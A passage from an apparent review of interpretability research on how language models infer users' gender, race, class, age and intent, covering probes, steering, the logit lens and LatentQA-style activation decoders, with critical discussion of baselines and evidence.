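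Comparing a probe with the wording is fair because a network can add knowledge from its training. Its activations are computed from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the user than the text does, but that knowledge can help the network interpret it. If "hook turn" never appears in a text classifier's few thousand training examples, the classifier has no weight for the phrase, while a network trained on text about Melbourne's traffic rules can use it to infer where the user lives. The floor measures how well a classifier does without such knowledge. In conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote to reveal the user's gender, the classifier is correct nearly every time.

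For the same reason, a score at the floor does not show that the probe reads only words. Two instruments that are both right 98% of the time may work in different ways, and the remaining 2% is too small to tell them apart. Garg's conclusion is therefore limited. These accuracies cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, but it may still have one.

The probe and the text classifier are both scored against the label in the prompt that produced the conversation, not against the model's guess about the user. A probe that correctly reads a mistaken guess is therefore marked wrong. A score well above the floor would show that activations are useful for classifying users, but not that the probe reads the model's guess.

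### What the replies leave open

Chen and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. Their probes became more accurate from layer to layer, which they took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But the reading probe reads the last word of a sentence that is the same in every conversation about a given attribute. That word's activations contain nothing about the user until successive layers bring in information from earlier tokens, so accuracy would rise with depth even if the layers brought in only a count of telltale words. *What gives you away* traced how the effect of a single added emoji moves through Llama-3.2-3B. The effect stays near the emoji in the early layers and typically reaches the final token around layer 16 of 28.

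Steering is a better reply because it doesn't depend on the wording floor. If the probes had found traces of wording that the network never uses, adding them to the activations would not change the suggested outfit from a shirt and jeans to a skirt and blouse. Steering therefore shows that the directions affect the answers, but not that they represent the user. A direction might stand for femininity in general, and pushing the network along it while it writes fashion advice could produce skirts regardless of who is asking. Several of the gender questions are open to this explanation, such as the ones about office make-up and shaving facial hair. The Hawaii answer is harder to explain this way because "no direct flights" is not a phrase about poverty, though budget travel advice does tend to mention connecting flights.

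*What gives you away* hints that the gender direction may respond to men mentioned in the text as well as to a male user. "My husband and I" reads as male at 0.97, slightly more than "My wife and I" at 0.95. Judging by who is likely to write each phrase, one would expect the reverse, but the word "husband" itself might raise the reading. The post's author doubts that this ordering would hold across more phrases and reports that separate tests tied the gender probe to the user, but gives no figures for those tests.

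The other gap is that steering pushes the activations by an amount the experimenter chooses, while an ordinary cue may move them much less, or affect the answer by another route. In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen and colleagues tried to connect cues to answers with a causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. They first measured how attributes in the input change the probe's reading, partly by deleting one word at a time. They then steered the models on 120 requests and found, in every model they tested, the same effects on the answers as stating the user's attribute in the prompt. They call the analysis "delicate" because the cues are subtle and other variables may be responsible.

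To show that a cue changes the answer by changing the model's guess about the user, an experimenter has to leave the cue in place, undo its effect on the guess, and see whether the tailoring goes away. It is not quite enough to show separately that cues change the probe's reading and that changing the reading changes the answer. *What gives you away* ran the full test on a single example. A user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the probe reads male at 0.88. Adding an emoji changes the reading to female at 0.90, and the answer shifts towards anxiety and reassurance. When the paper kept the emoji and steered the activations back towards male, the reassurance disappeared. But the steering took the male reading to 0.998, well above the original 0.88, so it did more than undo the emoji's effect.

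### Probes on real people's writing

If the probes had learned only the clichés of role-played chat, they should fail on text by real people. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users of known gender. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on men and on women, so guessing scores 0.5. Without further training, the reading probe scored 0.85 and the control probe 0.70. In the 2025 follow-up, probes trained on synthetic users identified the gender of real Reddit authors 89.5% of the time.

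Whatever the reading probe learned from invented conversations also works on real Reddit comments, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But wording alone also predicts gender well in these comments. The comments in the 2024 test came from a collection that Gjurković, Karan and colleagues assembled for *PANDORA Talks* (2020) from users who had stated their gender, mostly in the short self-descriptions beside their usernames. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) reports that a classifier using only word statistics identified the gender of 89.3% of the users in that collection. It misclassified 8.1% of the men and 14.4% of the women, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.89, slightly above the reading probe's 0.85.

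That comparison is unfair to the probe. The word classifier was trained on a large set of Reddit text, probably with far more than five comments per person, since users of known gender in the collection had written at least 2,000 on average. The probe was not trained on any Reddit comments. A fair baseline would be a word-count classifier trained on the same role-played conversations as the probe and tested on the same five comments. Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 follow-up reports one. The nearest available figure is the 0.76 that Garg's classifier scored on gender when trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's. If it did no better on Reddit, a probe scoring 0.85 or above would be well above the baseline. It probably would do no better, because Reddit comments differ more from role-played chat than one model's role-play differs from another's, but this is only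 a conjecture.

Even a clear win would be little evidence of silent inference, because the probe that transfers well, the reading probe, depends on a sentence that asks for the user's gender. Staab and colleagues had already shown that a model can infer gender from Reddit comments on request. The control probe, which reads the model when nobody has asked, scored only 0.70. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their training conversations, which included no requests like the ones they built from the Reddit comments. They may be right, but the evidence for unprompted inference is still weaker than the evidence for inference on request.

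### Looking without a trained classifier

One observation in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* avoids the problem of the wording floor because it involves no classifier that could have learned telltale words from labelled conversations. A language model's last step converts the activations of its final layer into probabilities for the next word. Applying that step to earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens, shows which word the network would produce if it stopped there. Chen and colleagues did this for a question about the user's gender that the chatbot had declined to answer. The correct gender ranked highest in the intermediate layers, but the last two layers overrode it. This evidence is limited because it is one example and the researchers had asked about gender.

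Whether a probe reads the model or only the wording matters because a gap between the probe's results and the model's answers is ambiguous. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* (2025), probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified users' age groups with accuracies of up to 95%, but when the experimenter asked the model for the user's age group, it overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the user's age. The model may encode an estimate that it cannot report, or it may encode no clear estimate and the probe may be inferring the age group from traces of the text. Steering the model towards the correct age group improved its answers, as expected, since the steering supplied the answer.

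The same project also tested how the probe responds when one user takes over from another. In 48 invented conversations, the first user announces the change. In one, for example, a child who has been asking about dinosaurs goes to bed and his mother sits down at the computer. The probe's reading changed to the new user's age group almost at once. In another 48 conversations the change was unannounced, and the reading changed within two turns on average. A word count over the whole conversation would still include the first user's messages, so the probe appears to track who is writing now. But a word count over the latest message alone might work just as well, and the project did not include one for comparison.

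Conversations whose wording suggests something different from their meaning would separate the two explanations more cleanly. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran such a test for a different property, which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the disguised property correctly 79% of the time. A word-based classifier and a classifier built on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a sentence's meaning, were correct about 62% of the time.

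For gender, a suitable message might come from a woman asking which razor to buy for her husband's beard. In the TalkTuner user study, the reading probe classified a woman as male after she told the chatbot "I don't own any dresses". A keyword counter would probably have leaned towards "female" because of the word "dresses", so the mistake could mean that the probe registered the negation. It could equally reflect a default towards "male" like the one in the newer models. Another approach is to train probes on one kind of evidence and test them on another, so that the vocabulary of the training examples helps little. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, did this by training on stated attributes and testing on names and occupations.

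## Probes tested on indirect cues: names, jobs, tastes and unstated intent

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes on users who stated their gender, race and class, then applied the same probes to users who gave only a name, a job or something they liked. A word counter that learned gender from "I'm a man" and "I'm a woman" could not infer the gender of a user who mentions only that she works as a nanny. If the probes still give the expected readings, they must be drawing on what the network itself associates with "nanny".

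### Learning from users who state who they are

The study uses four models with public weights: the French Magistral, with 24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the Chinese Qwen3, with 14 billion, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 billion, and OLMo 2, from a US non-profit, with 1 billion. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti generated 2,500 dialogues in which users state whether they are male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor.

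Every dialogue also mentions somebody else with a different attribute, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." Because both "rich" and "poor" appear, a probe can't just output "rich" whenever it detects that word, and has to identify which word describes the speaker. This addresses the concern that a gender probe responds to any man in the text, whoever is writing. A classifier that counts short phrases could still learn "I'm poor", but the probes stayed accurate on less formulaic messages, such as one from a pregnant user about a poor Black man who gave her his seat at a bus stop.

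Like Chen and colleagues' control probes, these probes read the last token of the prompt, with no sentence added to elicit information about the user. They are therefore better evidence of unprompted inference than reading probes.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti score the probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one woman and one man at random, and let *s* be the probe's score for "female". Then

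AUC = P(*s*(woman) > *s*(man)),

with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5, and 1 means that every woman scores higher than every man. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gave every woman 0.4 and every man 0.3 would have an AUC of 1, although with a cut-off of 0.5 it would classify everybody as male. On stated attributes, the average AUC was between 0.990 and 0.999 for the three larger models and 0.921 for OLMo.

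### Names, jobs and tastes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took the 50 most common first names for each gender and the 50 most common surnames for Black and for White people from US census records. They put each name into 25 messages such as "My name's Connor". On Magistral, the gender probe reached an AUC of 0.989 on first names and the race probe reached 0.984 on surnames. The other models showed the same pattern. However, very common names are the easiest case.

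For jobs, they compared the readings for 50 occupations with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. The table gives Spearman's ρ, which measures how well two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none).

| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral | 0.785 | 0.430 |

A probe's reading can follow the statistics closely and still be wrong about the person. For example, a man who mentions only that he is a nurse gives the model the same cue as a woman who does.

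To test the probe on tastes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used an earlier survey in which 398 Americans rated how strongly they associated 59 items, including sports, foods, clothes and vehicles, with each group. They kept the pairs of items that the respondents clearly distinguished and checked whether the probe put each pair in the same order. On GPT-OSS, it did so for 80.3% of pairs on gender and race and 68.3% on class, compared with 50% for guessing. On class, the probe did little better than guessing for clothes (51.2%) and music (52.6%).

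OLMo's training data is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could search it for the source of the associations. They drew passages about each job and sport from a sample of 10 billion tokens and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person in each. The share of women in these passages correlated with OLMo's gender reading at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports. This suggests that the model learned the associations from the text, but does not prove it.

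### Career advice from a favourite sport

GPT-5's activations are not public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could test only its behaviour. They asked it to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one, using 200 such pairs. When the user stated a gender ("As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?"), GPT-5 refused over 98% of the time and asked for more context. In the other condition, the user stated no gender, but the system prompt included the user's sport, imitating a chatbot's memory feature. GPT-5 then answered, and its advice followed the stereotype at reported rates of 82.7% for sports associated with men and 62.5% for sports associated with women.

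The paper's text describes both figures as rates of recommending the male job, which would make the effect of the sport 20 percentage points. Its figure instead labels them as rates of stereotypical recommendations, which would mean that GPT-5 recommended the male job 82.7% of the time for one group of sports and 37.5% for the other, a difference of 45 points. The figure's label seems more likely to be correct, because the corresponding rates for GPT-OSS were 68.1% and 61.8% when users stated their gender. If both were rates of recommending the male job, stating a gender would have changed GPT-OSS's recommendations by only six points, which would not fit well with the stereotyping that the paper reports.

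The sport changed the advice on either reading, but the set-up limits what can be concluded from this. GPT-5 had asked for more context, and the memory supplied some, so it may have answered as much because it had any fact at all about the user as because no gender was stated. Testing a gender-neutral fact in the memory would separate these explanations. The system prompt also told the model not to disclose what was in its memory, so it was following instructions when it didn't mention the sport. Finally, a sport could affect career advice without any guess about gender, since someone who boxes may seem suited to physical work.

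A test with names is less open to this last objection, because a first name has little to do with athletic ability. When GPT-OSS had no information about the user except a first name, it suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names as for male-sounding ones, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding names. The test used only ten names, each repeated 50 times.

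### When a stereotype outweighs a statement

Real users often give a mixture of statements and hints, and the two can conflict. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained probes only on the user's opening message, which either stated an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or disclosed nothing, with an extra "no information" category for the latter. In the next six rounds of conversation, the user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of one group.

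When users had not stated their demographics, the probe on Gemma classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations that mentioned stereotypically Asian items such as miso soup, compared with 7.4% of those that mentioned neutral items. On Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When users asked directly about their own demographics, the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time. Indirect questions could reveal the inference. For example, after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", with Korean street food and K-pop.

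These probes became less reliable as conversations moved further from the openings they were trained on. In neutral conversations, the age reading on Gemma and Llama drifted to "child" even though nobody had mentioned age, and Gemma's other readings became more random. The difference between stereotyped and neutral conversations is therefore better evidence than any single reading. The experimenters also added the start of a sentence about the user's attribute before taking each reading, as Chen and colleagues did with their reading probes, so the probes measure what the model infers when prompted to guess.

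Stating an identity reduced the effect of stereotypes but did not always prevent it. In one example, a man says that he is male and then talks about designing clothes. On Gemma, the probe identified the stereotyped group more often than the stated one (56.4% to 74.2% of conversations, against 23.9% to 39.3%) for non-binary users, White users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. Llama's probe mostly matched what users had stated, but it still identified the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Probe error cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

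Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes to correct the models by steering them towards the stated group. They measured the result with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word, so the group with the lowest surprisal is the one to which the model gives the highest probability. After steering, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups it did in every conversation. Too much steering made the models answer with only the group's name.

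This correction worked only when users had told the model who they were. When they had not, steering towards "no information" generally made the answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group more often, possibly because the probe learned this category from greetings without a self-description. Its direction may therefore represent a missing introduction rather than a neutral view of the user.

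### Whether the user wants praise or criticism

A model can also guess what kind of reply a user wants. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages in which people share something they have made and want either recognition or evaluation. Both kinds of message end with the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." They differ only in the preceding sentence, where the sender either expresses pride in something they rarely share or asks for blunt criticism.

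Kwon wrote eight versions of each sentence, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth. Word counts do not generalize from one version to another, and a classifier based on them scored 0.48, about chance. Applied to the activations just before the reply, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6 of Qwen2.5-3B and 1.00 at layer 24. It also reached 1.00 on the five other models. This is close to the test *How High Is 0.6?* calls for, in which the wording does not reveal the attribute.

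The senders in that experiment more or less state what they want. In a harder version, they only imply it, by mentioning that the object is a birthday present for their mother or that it is going in their portfolio. Probes identified the intent with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy across the six models, compared with 0.65 for a classifier using word counts. Kwon also applied a probe trained on stated wishes to 23 free-form messages that only hinted at them, such as one announcing six months of sobriety. The probe classified all 23 correctly, but Kwon had written the messages.

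A birthday present suggests affection as well as a wish for praise, so a probe could be detecting emotional warmth instead of intent. To separate the two, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent. A probe trained only on warm messages cannot use warmth to tell the intents apart, so if it also works on neutral messages, it must have learned something that the two settings share. On this test, where chance is 0.5, accuracy was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 0.75 to 0.80. Probes trained and tested in the same setting were always right, so some of what they learn is about intent in general and some, especially on Llama, is specific to the setting.

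The models' replies were less consistent. Three models gave unrequested feedback to 35–43% of the people who wanted recognition, and the other three to 7–18%. Steering the first three towards "recognise" raised their share of suitable replies from 57–65% to 85–98%. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was already perfect at layer 24, but steering there had almost no effect, and the replies changed only when Kwon steered at layer 28 or later. So even when a probe reads an intent correctly, the model's reply may not reflect it.

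This gap between representing an intent and acting on it is clearest for stated wishes; Kwon found it weaker and more variable for implied ones. Steering also reduced feedback that people wanted. On the two smaller Qwen models, the share of replies giving feedback to people who had asked for criticism fell from about 80% to about 10%. Another experiment tested whether people wanted sympathy or solutions. Probes again predicted the implied intent better than word counts did (0.71 to 0.86 against 0.57), but steering with random directions of the same size changed the replies as much as steering with the learned one.

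### Does this answer the objection about wording?

Neither Bouchaud and Ramaciotti nor Neplenbroek and colleagues report how well a classifier could do on their transfer tests from wording alone, so the answer has to rest on reasoning. A word-count classifier trained on "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man" would have no weight for "Connor" or "plumber", and would probably score about 0.5 on names. The gender probe's score of 0.989 therefore cannot come from telltale words in its training set, which convincingly answers the objection in its original form.

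A stronger form of the objection remains. Long before chatbots, researchers could represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that often appear near it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that such lists already encode associations with gender, race and class. A classifier built on them might rank jobs by their share of women quite well without containing any model of a user. Such a classifier would be a fairer baseline than word counts for names, jobs and tastes. The match with OLMo's training text would be expected under either explanation, so it does not help decide between them.

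If a probe is reading a guess about the user rather than an association between words, its output should depend on whom the cue describes. The neighbours in the training dialogues show that the probes can make this distinction for stated attributes. But the messages about names, jobs and tastes all describe the speaker. A sharper test would compare "I work as a nanny" with "I've just hired a nanny", and "My name's Connor" with "My son's name is Connor". If the gender reading changed only when the cue described the user, word association alone could not explain it.

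Finding an inference in the activations does not show that it affects the answer. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* reports a larger version of the test that leaves a cue in place and removes its effect on the activations. Yan, Wu and Le compared film recommendations after matched conversations with and without cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. The more a cue changed the activations, the more it tended to change the recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87 across 50 pairs. They then averaged the change in activations over many conversations to get a direction for each attribute, and removed that direction while the model wrote. In conversations with both race and gender cues, removing the gender direction on Mistral-7B lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-stereotyped films almost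 unchanged. On Qwen3-8B, removing one attribute's direction could also reduce the other's effect.

Yan, Wu and Le's direction contains everything that the cues add to the activations, including the cues' topic. A model might recommend films about Black history because the conversation was about Kwanzaa, without inferring anything about who was asking. They accept this and do not claim that the model first infers the user's identity. Nobody has yet combined their intervention with a probe that is trained on stated attributes and distinguishes the user from other people.

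### From written prompts to real conversations

All the hints so far come from messages that researchers composed, and probes trained on stated attributes may do much worse on ordinary conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained such probes on prompts like "Hi! I don't have much money", followed by an unrelated task. The probes had an AUC of 1.00 on similar prompts for all three models tested, but only 0.65 or 0.66 on conversations that were not written to reveal an attribute. Probes trained on conversations of this kind reached 0.91 or 0.92 on them, and between 0.84 and 0.93 on prompts with stated attributes.

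This is the strongest evidence against relying on transfer from stated attributes, but it doesn't directly refute Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. Each probe had to predict the model's own multiple-choice answer about the user, and the better probes had an advantage because they had trained on those answers. The averages also cover 13 attributes, including the user's trust in AI and preferred kind of evidence, and more than half of the test material probably consisted of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The training prompts also did not mention third parties.

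Models may also represent an attribute differently when the text states it than when the text only implies it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) found this in clinical notes, which describe a patient rather than the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, the words linked to Black patients were "black" and "African" when the notes stated race, but "Haiti" and "Caribbean" when they gave only a language or country of origin.

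Asking models directly appears to give even worse results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Llama-3.1 identified Black users 99.4% of the time when they stated their race, but at most 11.2% of the time from a name and less than 2% from the context of a conversation. The AUC of 0.984 for race from surnames came from a different model and different names, but that AUC and the low identification rate from names could both hold for the same model. A high AUC requires only that surnames common among Black Americans score higher than those common among White Americans, which can happen even when nearly every score is on the "White" side of the cut-off, so a name may shift the model's estimate without changing its answer.

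Comparisons of models' answers also suggest that a name is a much weaker cue than a direct statement of the attribute. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of task and attribute. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of them when the user's message stated the attribute, in nine when the cue was a human-written conversation history, and in one when it was a name in the system prompt.

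*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic test of probes. It used 34,532 real conversations from two collections, in which users had reported their own attributes. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, trained on these conversations, generally beat simple baselines in some of the later layers. But their best F1 scores, averaged equally over categories, were only around 0.4 with every category included and around 0.7 for a balanced choice between two. The topic of a conversation predicted the models' advice better than the user's demographics did.

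Real users also fall outside the categories that most of these probes allow. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's race probe places everyone on a line between Black and White, including a user from Seoul. The study's census names, wage data and survey are all American. The French and Chinese models also reproduced the American stereotypes, perhaps because all the models learned from much the same English text. The weak results on real conversations are hard to interpret because the labels are what users reported about themselves. A low score could mean that the model guessed wrongly or that it made no guess.

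## Decoders that answer questions about a model's activations

When a readout disagrees with what users report about themselves, either the readout is wrong or the model's guess is. Choi and colleagues, at Transluce, distinguish the two cases by comparing readouts with the model's revealed belief, meaning what its answers presuppose about the user. A linear probe for gender can report only gender, so they replace the probe with a decoder, a second language model trained to answer questions about the activations in ordinary English. Someone could ask the decoder what nationality the model has inferred for the user, even if nationality never came up in the decoder's training.

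### How a decoder works

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this approach in *LatentQA*. It normally uses two copies of one language model. The first copy, the subject model, processes a text while the researchers record its activations. The second copy is the decoder. In Choi and colleagues' version, the decoder's input is a row of question marks, one for each token of the recorded text, followed by a question in normal text. The researchers replace the activations at the question marks with the recorded ones, which is called patching. The decoder thus receives the subject model's activations but not the words that produced them.

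Without training, a language model is bad at answering questions about activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on questions about short texts, giving each method only Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token. On a scale from 0 to 1, the better of two untrained methods scored 0.12, and a trained LatentQA decoder scored 0.475.

The training examples are triples of activations *h*, a question *q* and the correct response *r*. Training adjusts a small set of added weights so that

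log *P*(*r* | *q*, *h*),

the log-probability that the decoder gives to the correct response, is as high as possible on average. Pan and colleagues had a commercial language model write instructions for the subject model, together with questions and answers about them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives an example: "In what way does the assistant craft its responses to the user?"

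The answers in this training data came from a language model that had not seen the subject model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that such answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations, and that training may then reward the decoder for guessing. Choi and colleagues reduce this problem by training only on examples where the subject model's replies show the belief.

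### Measuring a revealed belief

The training data, SynthSys, covers 80 user attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. In every example, a system prompt reveals something about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month. The user then asks a question whose answer depends on that fact, such as how many calories to eat per day.

The subject model answers each message twice. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the message and the reply but not the system prompt, and picks the value of the attribute that the reply assumed, or "none of the above". If a reply about what to wear to a friend's wedding recommends a dress, the judge will probably pick "female". Judges can favour options because of their position in the list, so the researchers repeat the question with the options in different orders. The revealed belief is the average of the judge's probabilities,

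*p*(*a*) = (1 / *Nm*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *P*(judge picks *a* | reply *i*, order *j*),

where *N* is the number of replies (two) and *m* the number of orders (ten, or six for gender). The measure depends on the judge's own stereotypes as well as the subject model's, since it was GPT-4.1-mini that connected the dress with a woman.

Choi and colleagues keep an example only if the most probable value is the one in the system prompt, and only if

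*p*(*a*) > *p*₀(*a*) + 0.01,

where *p*₀ is the same average when the system prompt is empty. The second condition is meant to exclude defaults, such as the assumption that a user lives in the United States. A margin of 0.01 is small for an average over two replies, and chance could easily exceed it. Two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, checked the remaining examples again before writing the decoder's questions and answers.

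About a fifth of the 399,232 candidates passed the filter for Llama-3.1-8B, and about a quarter of the 421,632 for Llama-3.1-70B. In most candidates, the replies did not clearly reflect the attribute, even though the system prompt supplied it. Scores on the examples that passed therefore measure how well a decoder does on clear cases, and provide little evidence about how well it does when the model's inference is uncertain.

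The researchers excluded six attributes from the main decoders' training: gender, age group, religious affiliation, geographic region, employment status and marital status. Two other datasets test the decoders on less familiar text. SelfDescribe contains 4,000 stereotypical first-person messages, such as one from a user who can't start the day without kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. Each message suggests a gender or one of about 60 countries, occupations or religions. The researchers reveal the model's belief about the user by adding a request for a Wikipedia infobox about them and starting the reply at the relevant line ("country ="). Two-thirds of the messages passed the filter for the 8B model.

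The third dataset, PRISM, contains real conversations with chatbots by people who also filled in a survey about themselves. Indirect questions worked much less well here. When Choi and colleagues asked the Llama models for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. The character's gender was therefore not evidence of what the model had inferred about the user. Asking the 8B model for an infobox and an obituary did work for gender, and the researchers kept the conversations in which both gave the same gender, whether or not it was correct. They found no suitable requests for the 70B model or for other attributes, so they used the survey answers instead.

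PRISM is the most useful dataset for testing whether a decoder reads the model's belief about the user or the attribute itself. In SynthSys and SelfDescribe, the filter removes every example in which the model's revealed belief differs from the intended attribute, so a decoder that tracks either one also tracks the other. Only the gender conversations in PRISM include cases where the model is wrong about the user.

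### What the decoders got right

Choi and colleagues measure consistency, control, and decoder-control alignment. In this table, *Â*(*h*) is the decoder's answer, *R*(*h*) is the revealed belief when the subject model runs on activations *h*, and *h*′ is an edited version of *h*.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How often *Â*(*h*) = *R*(*h*) |
| Control | How often *R*(*h*′) = *a*′, after an edit that changes the decoder's answer to *a*′ |
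| Decoder-control alignment | How often *Â*(*h*′) = *R*(*h*′) |

If an edit changes neither the decoder's answer nor the model's behaviour, control is low but alignment is not. Alignment falls when one changes without the other.

On PRISM, the 8B decoder's answer matched the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true genders did. A readout that follows the model's mistakes should agree with the model's belief more often than with the facts, as this one did.

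But the 73% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the revealed belief was "male". If the model took most of these users for men, a decoder with the same default would often match the revealed belief without reading anything about the individual user. Such a default is plausible, because when Holmov and colleagues averaged their summaries of the user over thousands of conversations, their probes classified the average user in Llama-3.1-8B as a man, though not with high confidence. However, Choi and colleagues chose the infobox and the obituary because they were not heavily biased. The simplest check would be to run the decoder with no activations, which *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends as standard for such decoders.

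For the 70B model, the decoder matched the true gender 47% of the time. Asking the model directly scored 26% when it answered freely and 6% when it chose from a list. The decoder did much better than direct asking, but no better than always naming the more common gender, which would be right about half the time or more because nearly everyone in a survey like this is a man or a woman. The 6% score is so far below chance that the model must have been avoiding the two common answers, perhaps by choosing "non-binary". Choi and colleagues suggest that direct asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. The drop from 56% fits that, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The result does not show that the decoder read the larger model's belief, because nobody had a measure of that belief to compare the decoder's answers with.

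For the other attributes, asking the model directly often worked well, especially with a list of options. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to gender being more sensitive. Decoders that had never trained on the six held-out attributes did at least about as well as asking directly in free form, except on the countries, occupations and religions in SelfDescribe.

When the decoders' training included all 80 attributes, they outperformed linear probes trained on the same SynthSys examples. On the PRISM attributes other than gender, they even outperformed probes trained on PRISM itself. The comparison somewhat favors the decoders, because they read every token of the user's message, while the probes read only the five tokens that mark the start of the chatbot's turn. Still, checking many attributes with probes would require a separate probe for each, and the probes transferred poorly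 to new kinds of text.

### Decoders that read well but steer badly

Researchers can also use a decoder to steer the subject model. To steer a Swiss user's conversation towards Lebanon, Choi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write ten questions with answers that fit a Lebanese user. They then adjusted the recorded activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give those answers. They put the edited activations back into the subject model and observed its behaviour.

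Two versions of the decoder were about equally good at reading the subject model's activations, but they differed when the researchers used them for steering. One version took activations from the middle of the subject model (layer 15 of the 8B model) and received them at its own first layer. The other took activations from every layer and received each at the matching layer. Steering through the one-layer decoder changed its answer to the new attribute but changed the subject model's behaviour much less. Steering through the all-layer decoder usually changed both.

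Two differences between the designs probably explain this. By layer 15, later tokens already contain information from the user's message, so an edit at that layer comes too late to remove all of the original cue. The one-layer decoder also runs layer-15 activations through its entire network, starting at the first layer, so a change that alters the decoder's answer may not affect the subject model's layer 16. In the all-layer version, each decoder layer receives what the same layer of the subject model would receive, so the two networks should respond similarly to a change.

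This explanation is incomplete, because a third design reads from every layer and still steers badly. It takes the keys and values, the numbers each layer uses to pass information between tokens, instead of the residual stream. It read about as well as the other two designs.

The training data also affected reading and steering differently. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' general questions was almost perfect at reading SelfDescribe but steered considerably worse than one trained on SynthSys. Decoders trained on SynthSys without the filter read less accurately, and some got worse as training went on, but their steering hardly changed. A decoder that steers well may therefore still give wrong answers, and one that answers accurately may not have found what drives the model's behaviour.

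Choi and colleagues compute alignment from probabilities rather than single answers. At each of the 20 steps, they multiply the subject model's probability by the decoder's, then average the products. The score rises with confidence as well as agreement, so two probabilities that matched exactly at 0.5 throughout would score only 0.25. The all-layer decoder scored well on gender and less well on country and other attributes, where its answer tended to change almost at once while the subject model's behaviour changed more slowly.

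### Turning up the "France" neurons

When researchers steer a model through a decoder, they search for an edit that changes the decoder's answer, so the edit is bound to suit the decoder. Choi and colleagues therefore also edited the model without using the decoder. They traced which neurons, the individual units inside a layer, most influence a given output, and from those they picked by hand 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and eight for South Korea.

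They then forced these neurons towards extreme values while the model read a user's message. For example, they might turn up the "France" neurons while the model read a message about kimchi. The harder they pushed, the more probability the model gave to France on the "country" line of the infobox. The decoder's answer followed this probability fairly closely, although the decoder had never trained on edits like this. The one-layer decoder did as well as the all-layer one, so it can evidently detect changes that affect the model's behaviour, even though it is a poor guide to making them.

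The user's message stays the same throughout this test, so a decoder that only worked out from the activations that the message mentioned kimchi, and then inferred the country itself, should have kept answering "South Korea". This is therefore the study's best evidence that the decoder's answers depend on the subject model's internal state. However, the test covers only three countries and uses neurons selected for their strong effect. It also doesn't show whether those neurons represent a French user or France in general, because a decoder that responded to any trace of France in the activations would also pass.

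### Decoders with a readable middle step

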